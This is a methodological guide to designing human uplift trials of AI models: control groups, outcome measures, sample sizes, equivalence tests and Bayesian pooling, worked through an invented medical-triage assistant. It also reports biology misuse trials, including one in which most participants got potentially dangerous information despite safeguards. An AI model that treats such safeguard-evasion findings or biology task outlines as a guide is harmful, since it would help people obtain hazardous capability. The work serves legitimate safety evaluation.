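A trial with the AI system's safeguards on measures the product that the public will get, while a trial with them off measures what people could do if they found a way round them. Leaving them on doesn't always make much difference. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

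### An invented specification

The following specification is for an assistant that helps adults without medical training decide how urgently to seek care. Everything in the table is invented, although researchers at Oxford have run a real trial of medical advice from chatbots.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release version 3.2 of the assistant as a free phone app in one country. The company will delay the release if people with the assistant underestimate emergencies more often than people without it. |
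| Question | How well do typical adults judge urgency now, using the app as released? |
| Users | Adults who live in the country, can read its main language and own a smartphone. At least a quarter are over 65, and at least a third left education after secondary school. |
| Screening | A questionnaire about jobs and training excludes anyone with medical, nursing or paramedic training. It includes unrelated questions so that applicants can't tell what the researchers are looking for. |
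| AI skill | Everyone does a ten-minute exercise with a chatbot on a subject other than health. Researchers sort people into three skill groups and assign them at random within each. People who have never used a chatbot can take part. |
| Training | None, apart from the app's own introduction. |
| Stand-ins | Participants imagine that they have the symptoms in a written case. They stand in for people who are really ill, and who may be frightened or in pain. |
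| Tasks | 24 cases based on anonymised calls to a medical helpline, six for each level of urgency: emergency, same day, within a week, and care at home. Three doctors agree on the right level without seeing the assistant's replies. Each participant gets one case from each level, in random order. |
| Stages | Did the participant mention the facts that determine the urgency? Did the assistant recommend the right level? Did the participant choose it? |
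| Not covered | Children, pregnancy, mental health crises, symptoms that change over several days, and whether people would act on their choice. |
| Own questions | After the four cases, participants with the assistant can ask it about a health concern of their own. A nurse is available. Researchers interview them about the answer but don't score it. |
| Time and place | At home, on their own phones, with up to 15 minutes for each case. |
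| Pay | A fixed fee, plus a small bonus for each correct choice. |
| Other tools | Web search, and advice from anyone at home. |
| Version and safeguards | Version 3.2 with its release settings, unchanged throughout. All safeguards stay on, including the automatic emergency warning. |
| Comparison and main measure | A control group has the same tools without the assistant. The main measure is the share of emergencies that people rate as less urgent. |
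| Limits of the claim | The result applies to adults judging written cases with this version. It is not evidence about people who are really ill, or about later versions. |

Emergencies make up a quarter of the cases, which is probably far more than on a real helpline. The researchers should report results for each level of urgency separately, and if they want an overall figure, they should weight the levels by how often they occur in real calls. The written cases should use a patient's words, such as "My chest feels tight when I climb the stairs", so that participants have to decide what to tell the assistant. If they were given a tidy list of symptoms, part of that decision would already be made.

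A different decision would change much of the table. If a health service wanted to know how well helpline volunteers could do with the assistant after a month's practice, the researchers would recruit volunteers, train them and let them practise before testing them.

### Signs of a bad specification

- No possible result would change the decision.
- It calls the participants "users" or "novices" without stating who qualifies.
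- It plans to test typical people for an hour and draw conclusions about determined attackers.
- The developer chose the tasks after seeing which ones the model does well.
- Nobody has checked in a pilot whether people without the AI can do the task.
- The participants work for the company that made the model, and the specification doesn't explain how this affects the claim.
- It names "the latest model" instead of a version, or doesn't mention whether safeguards are on.
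- It has no list of the tasks, routes and people it leaves out.

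## Choosing the comparison and the measures

The specification for the care-seeking assistant compares people who have the assistant with a control group who have the same tools without it. The company could have chosen another comparison, which would have answered a different question.

| People with the AI, compared with | Question |
|---|---|
| People with the internet but no AI | What does AI add to what people can find for themselves? |
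| People with their usual tools, including any AI | What would this release add to what people already have? |
| People with an earlier model | Does the new version change what people achieve? |
| People with a human expert to ask | Could the AI replace the expert's advice? |
| Experts without AI | Does the AI bring beginners up to a professional standard? |
| The model alone | How much of the model's ability do people get out of it? |

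Paskov and colleagues distinguish a control group from a baseline, which is a reference point for judging the size of an effect. Researchers can randomly assign parents to use a chatbot or a search engine, but they can't randomly make someone a paediatrician. Scores from experts and from the model alone are therefore baselines, and a difference between parents' and paediatricians' scores has many causes besides the chatbot.

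METR's pilot with two Anthropic models used an earlier model as the control. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) similarly compared two structured AI agents, which help patients prepare for a doctor's appointment, with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Everyone in these trials had some AI, so neither trial can show whether people do better with AI than without it. A series of such trials can also miss a large cumulative change. If five successive models each raise the completion rate by a fifth, the final rate is about 2.5 times the original (1.2⁵), although no single trial found a large increase. Someone Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

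Some uplift studies let the control group consult human experts. This comparison would suit a health service that is thinking of replacing its helpline nurses with a chatbot, because the chatbot might do better than a search engine but worse than a five-minute call to a nurse. The comparison is too strict where people have no nurse to call.

Zhang and colleagues compared novices with AI to experts without it. The novices scored higher on a virology test (27.7% against 22.2%) and lower on a molecular biology test (25.3% against 32.5%). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and many of them would now use AI in their own work. A threshold based on expert-level work can't be applied until it's clear whether the human experts have AI, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds don't specify this.

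### When the internet contains AI

"Internet only" no longer describes a control group without AI, because an ordinary search engine now gives participants some AI help even if everyone follows the rules. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, appear for about 43% of queries, up from about 15%, according to Similarweb data in Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they read such summaries.

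A change in the tools available to the control group can change the result even if the AI under test stays the same. The invented dosing trial had a risk ratio of 1.6 (80% in the AI group against 50% in the control group). If search summaries raised the control group to 65%, the ratio would fall to 1.23.

Researchers can try to keep the control group from using AI. In the 2025 laboratory trial, researchers blocked AI summaries and chatbots on the control group's devices and on the network. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. Blocking AI keeps trials from different years more comparable, and it suits questions about what AI in general makes possible. However, people may still land on pages that an AI wrote.

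For a release decision, it is usually better to let participants keep their ordinary tools, because the developer needs to know what the release would add to them. The control group's tools will then improve each year. Researchers should record which search engine participants used and how often AI summaries appeared, so that later readers know what "no AI" meant.

### The score of the model alone

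*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 UK adults judged written medical scenarios. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

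The model-alone score suggests that most of the loss happened in the conversation, so a more knowledgeable model might not have helped much. Without that score, a reader might conclude from the human results that the models knew too little medicine. The models' own judgement also needed work when the task was to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

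People with AI can do better than people without it and still do worse than the AI by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology test, novices using AI scored 25.3%, which was higher than the control group but about half the 49.2% that models scored alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone at 21.1%.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that the first pattern is common. They put different measures on one scale with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected slightly for small samples. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or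 the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them improved results when the person was better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

The same researchers now use AI agents to find and analyse studies as they appear. The October 2026 results in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) cover 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI.

| People with AI, compared with | Effects | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
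|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The loss compared with the better of the person alone and the AI alone is less certain. Fewer than a tenth of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Picking the higher of two noisy scores also makes the baseline slightly too high. Results varied a lot between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models are probably old. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies found effects in the same direction.

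Every trial should also test the model alone. This costs little compared with recruiting people, and it helps explain a disappointing result. As METR (2026) points out in a post about the laboratory trial, an uplift trial measures the combined effect of a model's capability and people's ability to use it. If the model alone does much better than its users, their results may improve with practice.

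When researchers test the model alone, they should give it the same tasks as the participants and score it the same way. They need several attempts at each task because the model's answers vary; Bean and colleagues took 60 responses from each model for each scenario. Researchers also need to state what information the model received, because a model that scores well on complete scenarios may not do as well when people leave facts out. A chatbot can't do some tasks alone, such as growing cells in a dish, but researchers can still test it on the written parts of the job.

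### Completion, partial progress and time

The completion rate is easy to understand and usually closest to what the decision-maker cares about, but it is a poor measure when hardly anyone finishes. Suppose 200 people try to build a weather station that sends its readings to a website, and half of them use AI. They have to choose the parts, wire them up, program the device and get it online.

| Last stage finished | Without AI | With AI |
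|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 |
| Chose the parts | 30 | 25 |
| Wired them up | 15 | 25 |
| Programmed the device | 10 | 24 |
| Got it online | 5 | 6 |

Thirty people with AI got as far as programming the device, compared with 15 without. The completion rates, 5% and 6%, don't show this difference. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with AI would have got further 54% of the time, the one without AI 24% of the time, and they would have tied 22% of the time.

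In the 2025 laboratory trial, a pass/fail measure concealed small gains at most stages, but each task also had an easier milestone. Participants had to transfer living cells to fresh containers three times in a row to pass the cell-growing task, but only once to reach its milestone. Multiple-choice tests can also give partial credit. When a question had several correct statements, Zhang and colleagues counted how many statements a participant would have to add to or remove from their answer to make it correct.

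Measuring partial progress can make an AI look more useful than it is. If the last stage of building the weather station is the hard one, AI may help more people reach that stage without helping more of them finish. Researchers should also report the completion rate, and define the stages before the trial so that nobody can choose them afterward to make the AI look good.

Time has its own trap, because people who never finish have no finishing time. Say ten people in each group have 30 minutes for a task. Without AI, five finish, in 10 minutes on average. With AI, nine finish, in 14 minutes on average. AI seems to slow people down, but only because it helped four slower people finish at all. Counting everyone, with 30 minutes for those who ran out of time, gives:

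Without AI: (5 × 10 + 5 × 30) / 10 = 20 minutes

With AI: (9 × 14 + 1 × 30) / 10 = 15.6 minutes

Statisticians call this a restricted mean. It depends on the time limit, so the report should give the completion rates next to it.

### Workload and satisfaction

Researchers often use two questionnaires to find out what the work was like. One is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s to measure how demanding a task was. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort, and frustration, each from 0 to 100. A higher number always means a heavier load, so the performance rating runs from 0 for perfect to 100 for failure, which some people get the wrong way round.

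In the original scoring, participants also choose which item in each of the 15 possible pairs of the six items contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose an item is its weight.

| Item | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 60 | 1 | 60 |
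| Frustration | 70 | 3 | 210 |

This invented parent has a weighted score of 1,030 / 15, or about 69. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which gives 55 for the same parent, so scores from studies that use different versions are not comparable.

John Brooke's System Usability Scale, from 1986, measures participants' opinions of the product. Participants rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". The researcher subtracts 1 from each favourable rating, subtracts each unfavourable rating from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies by 2.5. Someone who gives every favourable statement a 4 and every unfavourable one a 2 scores 10 × 3 × 2.5 = 75. The maximum score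 is 100, but scores are not percentages.

NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, can be used with both groups in an uplift trial because both do the task. The System Usability Scale is for rating a product, so the control group would have to rate their search engine. None of the scale's ten statements is about whether the system's answers were right.

### Why opinions can't replace results

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, AI made novices much more accurate but also appeared to make them more frustrated. A language model used to analyze their written responses detected signs of frustration 38.6 percentage points more often in the AI group. Measuring only frustration would have suggested that AI made things worse. Confidence, by contrast, overstated performance in both groups. When participants said they were 100% sure, those with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and those without it about 35%.

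Groups' opinions of AI can also diverge while the AI stays much the same. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration on the NASA-TLX. Even experts at a task can misjudge how AI affects their work. Programmers in a METR trial thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

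Opinions can't show whether advice worked, but they are still worth collecting. They may show whether people will keep using a product, or why they ignored good advice.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

A person may do a task well with AI and learn nothing from it. This hardly matters for the dosing chatbot if the parent can ask again next time. It matters more if people have to check the AI's work or may lose access to the AI. In a misuse trial, measuring what participants learn can help show whether closing an attacker's account would still help after weeks of assistance.

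Researchers measure retained skill by taking the AI away from everyone and giving both groups the same test. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues did this in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* with management consultants who attempted data-science tasks outside their expertise. One group had ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group had similar training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Scores on the tasks were expressed as a percentage of the average for data scientists working without AI. The ChatGPT group scored higher than the control group by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. ChatGPT users who already knew some coding matched the data scientists in coding and statistics.

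The ChatGPT group did better on the tasks, but when both groups answered technical questions afterwards without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that it knew more than the control group. The ChatGPT group was also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. The abstract gives 573 participants, while the main text describes a trial of 986 consultants, of whom 487 submitted work. The size of the gains is uncertain because so many consultants dropped out, and those who did may have differed between the groups.

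In the consultants' trial, AI users learned no more than the control group. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that AI users learned less. The researchers asked 52 mostly junior software developers to write code with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which published the trial, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

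Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it is weak evidence of what anyone would remember a month later.

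Other trials have not found the same loss. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes one by Franco and colleagues in which 572 students had a short Esperanto lesson and then practised with or without ChatGPT. The two groups did about equally well in an exam without AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* summarises a three-month trial with patent attorneys, in which senior lawyers who used AI developed better judgement than those who didn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but had more strong results and more weak ones. AI evidently doesn't always damage learning, but a trial that tests people only while they have the AI can't show whether it did.

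### Scoring the care-seeking trial

The company's main measure is the share of emergencies that people rate as less urgent. Bean and colleagues' trial supports this choice, because participants tended to underestimate how urgent a case was, with or without AI. Each participant in the company's trial judges one emergency, and the company counts a miss if they give any answer other than "emergency" or don't answer within 15 minutes.

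An assistant that told everybody to call an ambulance would get a perfect score on this measure. The company therefore also needs to count unnecessary emergency visits and set a limit on them. It could then combine all the mistakes into one secondary score, with more points for more harmful ones. Doctors and patients would have to agree on the points before the trial. These are invented:

| Right level | Chose emergency | Chose same day | Chose within a week | Chose care at home |
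|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Same day | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Within a week | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Care at home | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose there are 100 people in each group. In the control group, 30 people rate the emergency as "same day" and 20 would go to hospital with something they could treat at home. With the assistant, the numbers are 20 and 45. Everyone gets the other cases right.

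Control group: 30 × 6 + 20 × 2 = 220 points

With the assistant: 20 × 6 + 45 × 2 = 210 points

People with the assistant make more mistakes (65 against 50) but do slightly less harm. That result depends heavily on the scoring. If an unnecessary emergency visit counted for three points, the harm totals would be 240 without the assistant and 255 with it. The assistant would also look worse if cases were weighted by how common they are. With emergencies at 5% of real calls and home care at 40%, these two mistakes would add up to 0.25 points per call without the assistant and 0.42 with it. The company should publish the number of each kind of mistake so that readers can apply their own weights.

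The control group uses its usual web search, including AI summaries. The company also tests the assistant alone on all 24 written cases, 50 times each, and scores its answers by the same rule. If the assistant alone misses 2% of emergencies and the people using it miss 20%, the company should look at the saved conversations before it pays for a better model.

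## How many participants are needed

The number of participants depends on the purpose of the trial. Five people may be enough to find the worst problems in a chatbot. Measuring how often it fails usually takes dozens or hundreds, and it often takes more to compare people who have the chatbot with people who don't.

### Finding problems

Suppose 31% of parents overlook the dose because the chatbot puts it at the end of a long paragraph. Each participant then has a 69% chance of not running into this problem. If participants are independent of each other, the chance that two in a row avoid it is 0.69 × 0.69, and the chance that five do is 0.69⁵, or about 16%. In general, if a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is:

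1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users affected (p) | Chance of finding it with 5 participants | With 15 participants | Participants for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.6% | 7 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 22 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 230 |

The 31% figure comes from *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000), a short article that made five the best-known number in usability testing. The figure is the average share of problems that a single user revealed across many projects Nielsen had studied with Tom Landauer. Nielsen advises a developer who can afford 15 participants to run three tests with five people each and fix the design in between, because some fixes don't work and others create new problems. Later rounds can also reveal deeper problems that participants don't reach while they are stuck on superficial ones. For a product with two very different groups of users, Nielsen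 recommends testing three or four people from each.

*Why and when five test users aren’t enough* argues that the formula ignores differences between individuals and relies on an optimistic value of p. The paper's own data fit the formula when the researchers counted problems, but could be very misleading about which problems were frequent or severe. In Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), the worst set of five users found only 55% of the known problems, while other sets found 99%. A developer who runs one test cannot tell which kind of set it got.

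Using an average value of p also makes a test look more thorough than it is. If a product has ten problems, five that each affect 52% of users and five that each affect 10%, the average is 31%, and the formula predicts that five participants will find 84% of the problems. But they will find about 97% of the common ones and 41% of the rare ones, or 69% overall. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* therefore limits the claim to problems that affect more than a third of users, and adds that a tester who changes the users or the tasks has to start again.

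The total number of problems is also unknown. *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* gives an example in which eight participants reveal ten problems. Although the last two participants reveal nothing new, the testers have probably missed some problems. Two of the ten affected only one participant each, and a slightly different group would not have revealed them. If many problems turn up only once, testers should test more participants.

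Nielsen's advice still makes sense for formative evaluation, where missing a problem in one round matters less because another round will follow. It is a bad basis for a release decision. A five-person test has a 95% chance of missing a fault that gives one parent in 100 a dangerous dose.

### Estimating a rate

A developer may instead want to know what share of parents get the dose right. If 12 out of 15 do, the best estimate is 80%, but the range around it is wide. The usual textbook method for calculating that range, the Wald interval, works badly for small samples. If none of the 15 parents fail, it gives a failure rate of 0% with no margin of error, even though 15 parents are too few to show that failure is impossible.

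The adjusted Wald interval fixes this by adding a few imaginary successes and failures before doing the calculation:

p̃ = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

interval = p̃ ± z × √(p̃(1 − p̃) / (n + z²))

Here x is the number of participants with the result of interest, n is the total number of participants, and z depends on how confident the developer wants to be. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, which adds about two successes and two failures to the observed results. If 12 of 15 participants succeed, p̃ is 0.739 and the interval runs from 54% to 94%.

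When nobody fails, the developer mainly wants to know how high the true failure rate could be. That needs only an upper limit, for which z is 1.645 at 95% confidence:

p̃ = 1.353 / 17.706 = 0.076

upper limit = 0.076 + 1.645 × 0.063 = 0.18

Even if a product works for all 15 users, the FDA's minimum for each group, it could still fail up to about 18% of the time. The formula for finding problems gives the same answer, because a problem that affects 18% of users has a 5% chance of affecting none of 15 participants (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The developer would need 59 participants with no failures to put the limit below 5%, and 299 to put it below 1%.

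When failures are common, the developer can choose the sample size by deciding how precise the estimated failure rate has to be. For a rate near 50%, about 96 participants give a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, and about 385 give a margin of five.

### Comparing two groups

An uplift trial has to estimate two rates and the difference between them. This formula gives the approximate number of people for each group:

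n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- **n** is the number of participants in each group.
- **p₁** is the expected completion rate in the control group.
- **p₂** is the completion rate with the AI that the researchers want to be able to detect.
- **zα** depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, meaning a significant result when the AI makes no difference. For a 5% risk it is 1.96 if the test looks for a change in either direction (two-sided) and 1.645 if it looks only for an improvement (one-sided).
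- **zβ** depends on the statistical power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. It is 0.84 for 80% power, 1.28 for 90% and 1.645 for 95%.

The terms p(1 − p) measure how much results vary between people, which is greatest when the rate is 50%.

Take the invented trial of the care-seeking assistant. Suppose that 45% of people without the assistant recognise the emergency (fewer than in the scoring example), and that the company wants to detect a rise to 55%. With a two-sided 5% test and 80% power:

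n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01 ≈ 389

The company needs about 390 people per group, or 780 in all. If it expects 15% of them to drop out, it should recruit about 920. The number is sensitive to the company's choices:

| Plan | Participants per group |
|---|---|
| 45% to 55%, 5% false alarms, 80% power | 389 |
| The same, but a rise to 65% | 94 |
| The same, but a rise to 50% | 1,562 |
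| 45% to 55%, 5% false alarms, 95% power | 644 |
| 45% to 55%, 0.5% false alarms, 80% power | 659 |

Halving the difference that a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs. The company should therefore choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change its decision, rather than the difference it hopes to see. MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* calls this smallest difference the critical difference.

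The designs in the last two rows need about the same number of participants, but one guards against false positives and the other against missed effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter 0.5% threshold for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. That is reasonable for a company that wants to advertise its assistant. In a misuse trial, however, missing a real uplift may be much worse than a false alarm, so extra participants are better used to increase power. A trial with a 0.5% threshold and low power would more often make a dangerous model look safe.

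When the outcome is an average, such as an average test score, rather than a completion rate, the formula is n = 2(zα + zβ)² / d², where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no earlier evidence. At its 0.5% threshold and 80% power, a trial then needs 167 to 296 people per group.

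Finding out whether the AI helps some people more than others takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. To compare older and younger people, for example, researchers have to estimate the AI's effect in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. Halving the sample doubles the variance of each estimate, and the subtraction doubles it again. The care-seeking company would need about 1,560 people per group to detect a ten-point gap between the two effects.

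Few uplift trials are that large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial of the median size, with 55 people in each of two groups, has 80% power only if the effect is at least about as large as a rise from 45% to 70%.

### The 2025 laboratory trial's calculation

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how a careful sample-size calculation can go wrong. The researchers had to guess how many novices would complete three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

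| Task | Assumed success without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% |

If the tasks were independent, multiplying these rates would give 13% without AI and 31% with it. The researchers assumed that people who succeeded at growing cells would also tend to succeed at producing a virus, which raised the rates for the whole sequence to 18.8% and 40.4%. They chose a one-sided 5% test and 90% power:

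n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) / 0.216² ≈ 73

A slightly different version of the formula, which uses the average of the two rates to set the false-alarm threshold, gives the researchers' figure of about 75 per group. They aimed to recruit 160 people to allow for dropouts, and got 153.

The assumptions were too optimistic. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% and 27%, which would have required about 116 people per group. In the trial, only 6.6% of the control group finished.

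Suppose the AI had doubled novices' odds of finishing. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so a completion rate of 6.6% means odds of 0.066 / 0.934, or 0.071. Doubling them gives 0.141, or a completion rate of 12.4%. The trial would have needed about 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as it had, to have a 90% chance of detecting that rise. The researchers estimated its actual power, or chance of detecting an effect, at about 36% for a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling.

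The formula itself becomes unreliable when successes are this rare. The researchers had planned to use a test based on the same approximation, but replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts. They made the change before they knew which results came from which group.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no uplift"

A significance test checks whether the results would be surprising if the AI made no difference. A small trial rarely produces surprising results, so it will usually find no significant difference even if the AI helps. A developer who treated the lack of a significant difference as evidence of safety could get a good result by recruiting fewer people.

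The confidence interval is more informative. In the laboratory trial, the risk ratio for completing the whole sequence was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with the AI making novices much less likely to finish, or more than twice as likely. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* reported gains that were not statistically significant. It noted that significance is a limited measure of risk and that there is no agreement on how large a gain would matter.

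An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the uplift is small. The researchers first set a margin, the largest uplift they would consider acceptable, then check whether the results contradict the assumption that the true uplift is at least that large. A full equivalence test also rules out a large negative effect, but a safety claim about misuse only needs to rule out a large uplift, which is called a non-inferiority test. The claim holds if the upper confidence limit for the uplift is below the margin.

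For a difference between two completion rates, the upper limit at 95% confidence is:

(p₂ − p₁) + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

In the laboratory trial, five of 76 people finished without AI and four of 77 finished with it. The upper limit for the uplift is therefore −1.4 + 1.645 × 3.8, or about 5 percentage points, though the approximation is rough with so few successes. If the researchers had set a margin of ten points beforehand, they could have claimed that the uplift was smaller than that. If they had set the margin at a doubling of the completion rate, they could not have made that claim, because the upper limit for the risk ratio is about 2.3.

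The choice of margin can therefore decide the verdict. Ten points sounds strict, but from a starting rate of 6.6% it would allow the AI to multiply the number of successful novices by 2.5. A ratio is usually a better margin when the starting rate is low and each success could do great harm. It also costs more. With a true control rate of 6.6%, no real uplift and 90% power, a trial needs about 106 people per group to rule out a rise of ten points, but about 505 to rule out a doubling:

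n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × (0.934 / 0.066) / (ln 2)² ≈ 505

The care-seeking company has a similar question, because it plans to delay the release if the assistant makes people miss more emergencies. Suppose it wants 80% power to rule out an increase of five percentage points or more. If the assistant makes no difference, the company needs about 1,225 people per group. If the assistant reduces missed emergencies from 55% to 45%, it needs only about 137 per group, because the true effect is far from the five-point margin.

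Equivalence tests, unlike ordinary tests, are easier to pass when something hides a difference between the groups, and this makes a safety claim easier to support. Participants with AI may not use it, people in the control group may use it secretly, or the task may be so hard that everyone fails. Researchers trying to demonstrate an effect have an incentive to prevent these faults, but a developer hoping to show no uplift benefits from them. A safety claim therefore also needs evidence that the trial could have detected uplift, such as results from an easier task on which the AI is already known to help.

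### Several tasks per person

Giving each participant more tasks is cheaper than recruiting more people, but it adds less information. Someone who is good at one task will probably be good at the next. If each person does m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person, the number of independent results is roughly:

(people × m) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between one person's results on different tasks is 0.3, 100 people doing four tasks each provide about as much information as 211 people doing one task each. Ten people doing 40 tasks each also produce 400 results, but these provide only about as much information as 31 people doing one task. No number of tasks would raise that above about 33 (10 / 0.3).

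In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ten participants without a scientific background did many written tasks over two months, while most of the 47 with a technical background did a single long one. Repeated tasks can show a lot about how those ten people work with AI, but much less about how novices in general do. Treating each answer as if it came from a different person would make the uncertainty interval far too narrow.

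Researchers can use fewer participants if each person does several tasks, some with the AI and some without it, in random order, because differences in ability between people largely cancel out. However, participants may learn something from the AI that helps them later without it, which makes the uplift look smaller. So this design suits short, unrelated questions better than weeks of laboratory work.

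The tasks are also a sample. The care-seeking trial has only six emergency cases, so if the assistant is good at chest pain and bad at strokes, the result depends on how many of each there are. Writing more cases would help with this, but recruiting another thousand people would not.

### Pooling results across tasks

When few people finish any one task, researchers can combine evidence from several. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by treating the AI's effects on different tasks as related but not identical, and estimates both the average effect and how much the effects vary. This approach, known as partial pooling, is a compromise between two others. The simplest way to combine the results is to add up all the successes, which assumes that the AI has the same effect on every task. Analysing each task separately assumes that results on one task provide no information about the others.

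Tasks with little data then move towards the average. A simplified version of the calculation, using logarithms of the risk ratios, is:

ln(pooled ratio) = w × ln(task's own ratio) + (1 − w) × ln(average ratio)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the task's own result, and τ is the amount by which true effects vary between tasks. Suppose a task has a ratio of 0.8 and s is 0.65, while the average ratio is 1.4 and τ is 0.3. The weight w is then 0.18, and the pooled ratio is 1.27. If s were 0.1, w would be 0.9 and the pooled ratio would be 0.85.

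*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used a fuller model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate was 1.32 because results on other tasks had favoured the AI. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the model and the data. The estimated probability that the AI helps at all on such a task was about 86%.

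Statements like these are more useful to someone making a decision than "not significant", but they depend on the model. Its designers have to choose starting assumptions, called priors, which can strongly affect the estimates when there are few results. They also have to judge whether the tasks are similar enough to pool. Most participants grew cells but very few completed the whole sequence, so an estimate for the sequence that relies heavily on results from the easier task may be wrong. The researchers added the pooled analysis after seeing the results. They tried several models, which gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. Another team planning to pool should choose its model and priors before the trial, and use simulated data to work out how many participants it needs.

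### What a pilot can and can't settle

A pilot is a small trial run with people who won't take part in the main study. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends trying out the whole procedure, including the random assignment and the AI connection, and asking participants to explain the instructions in their own words. The researchers should report what they changed as a result.

A pilot is much less useful for estimating the numbers that go into the sample-size formula. If two of ten people finish the task, the adjusted Wald interval for the completion rate runs from 5% to 52%. If eight of 40 finish, it still runs from 10% to 35%. The effect of the AI is even harder to estimate. Researchers who go ahead only when a pilot shows a large effect will tend to plan a main trial that is too small.

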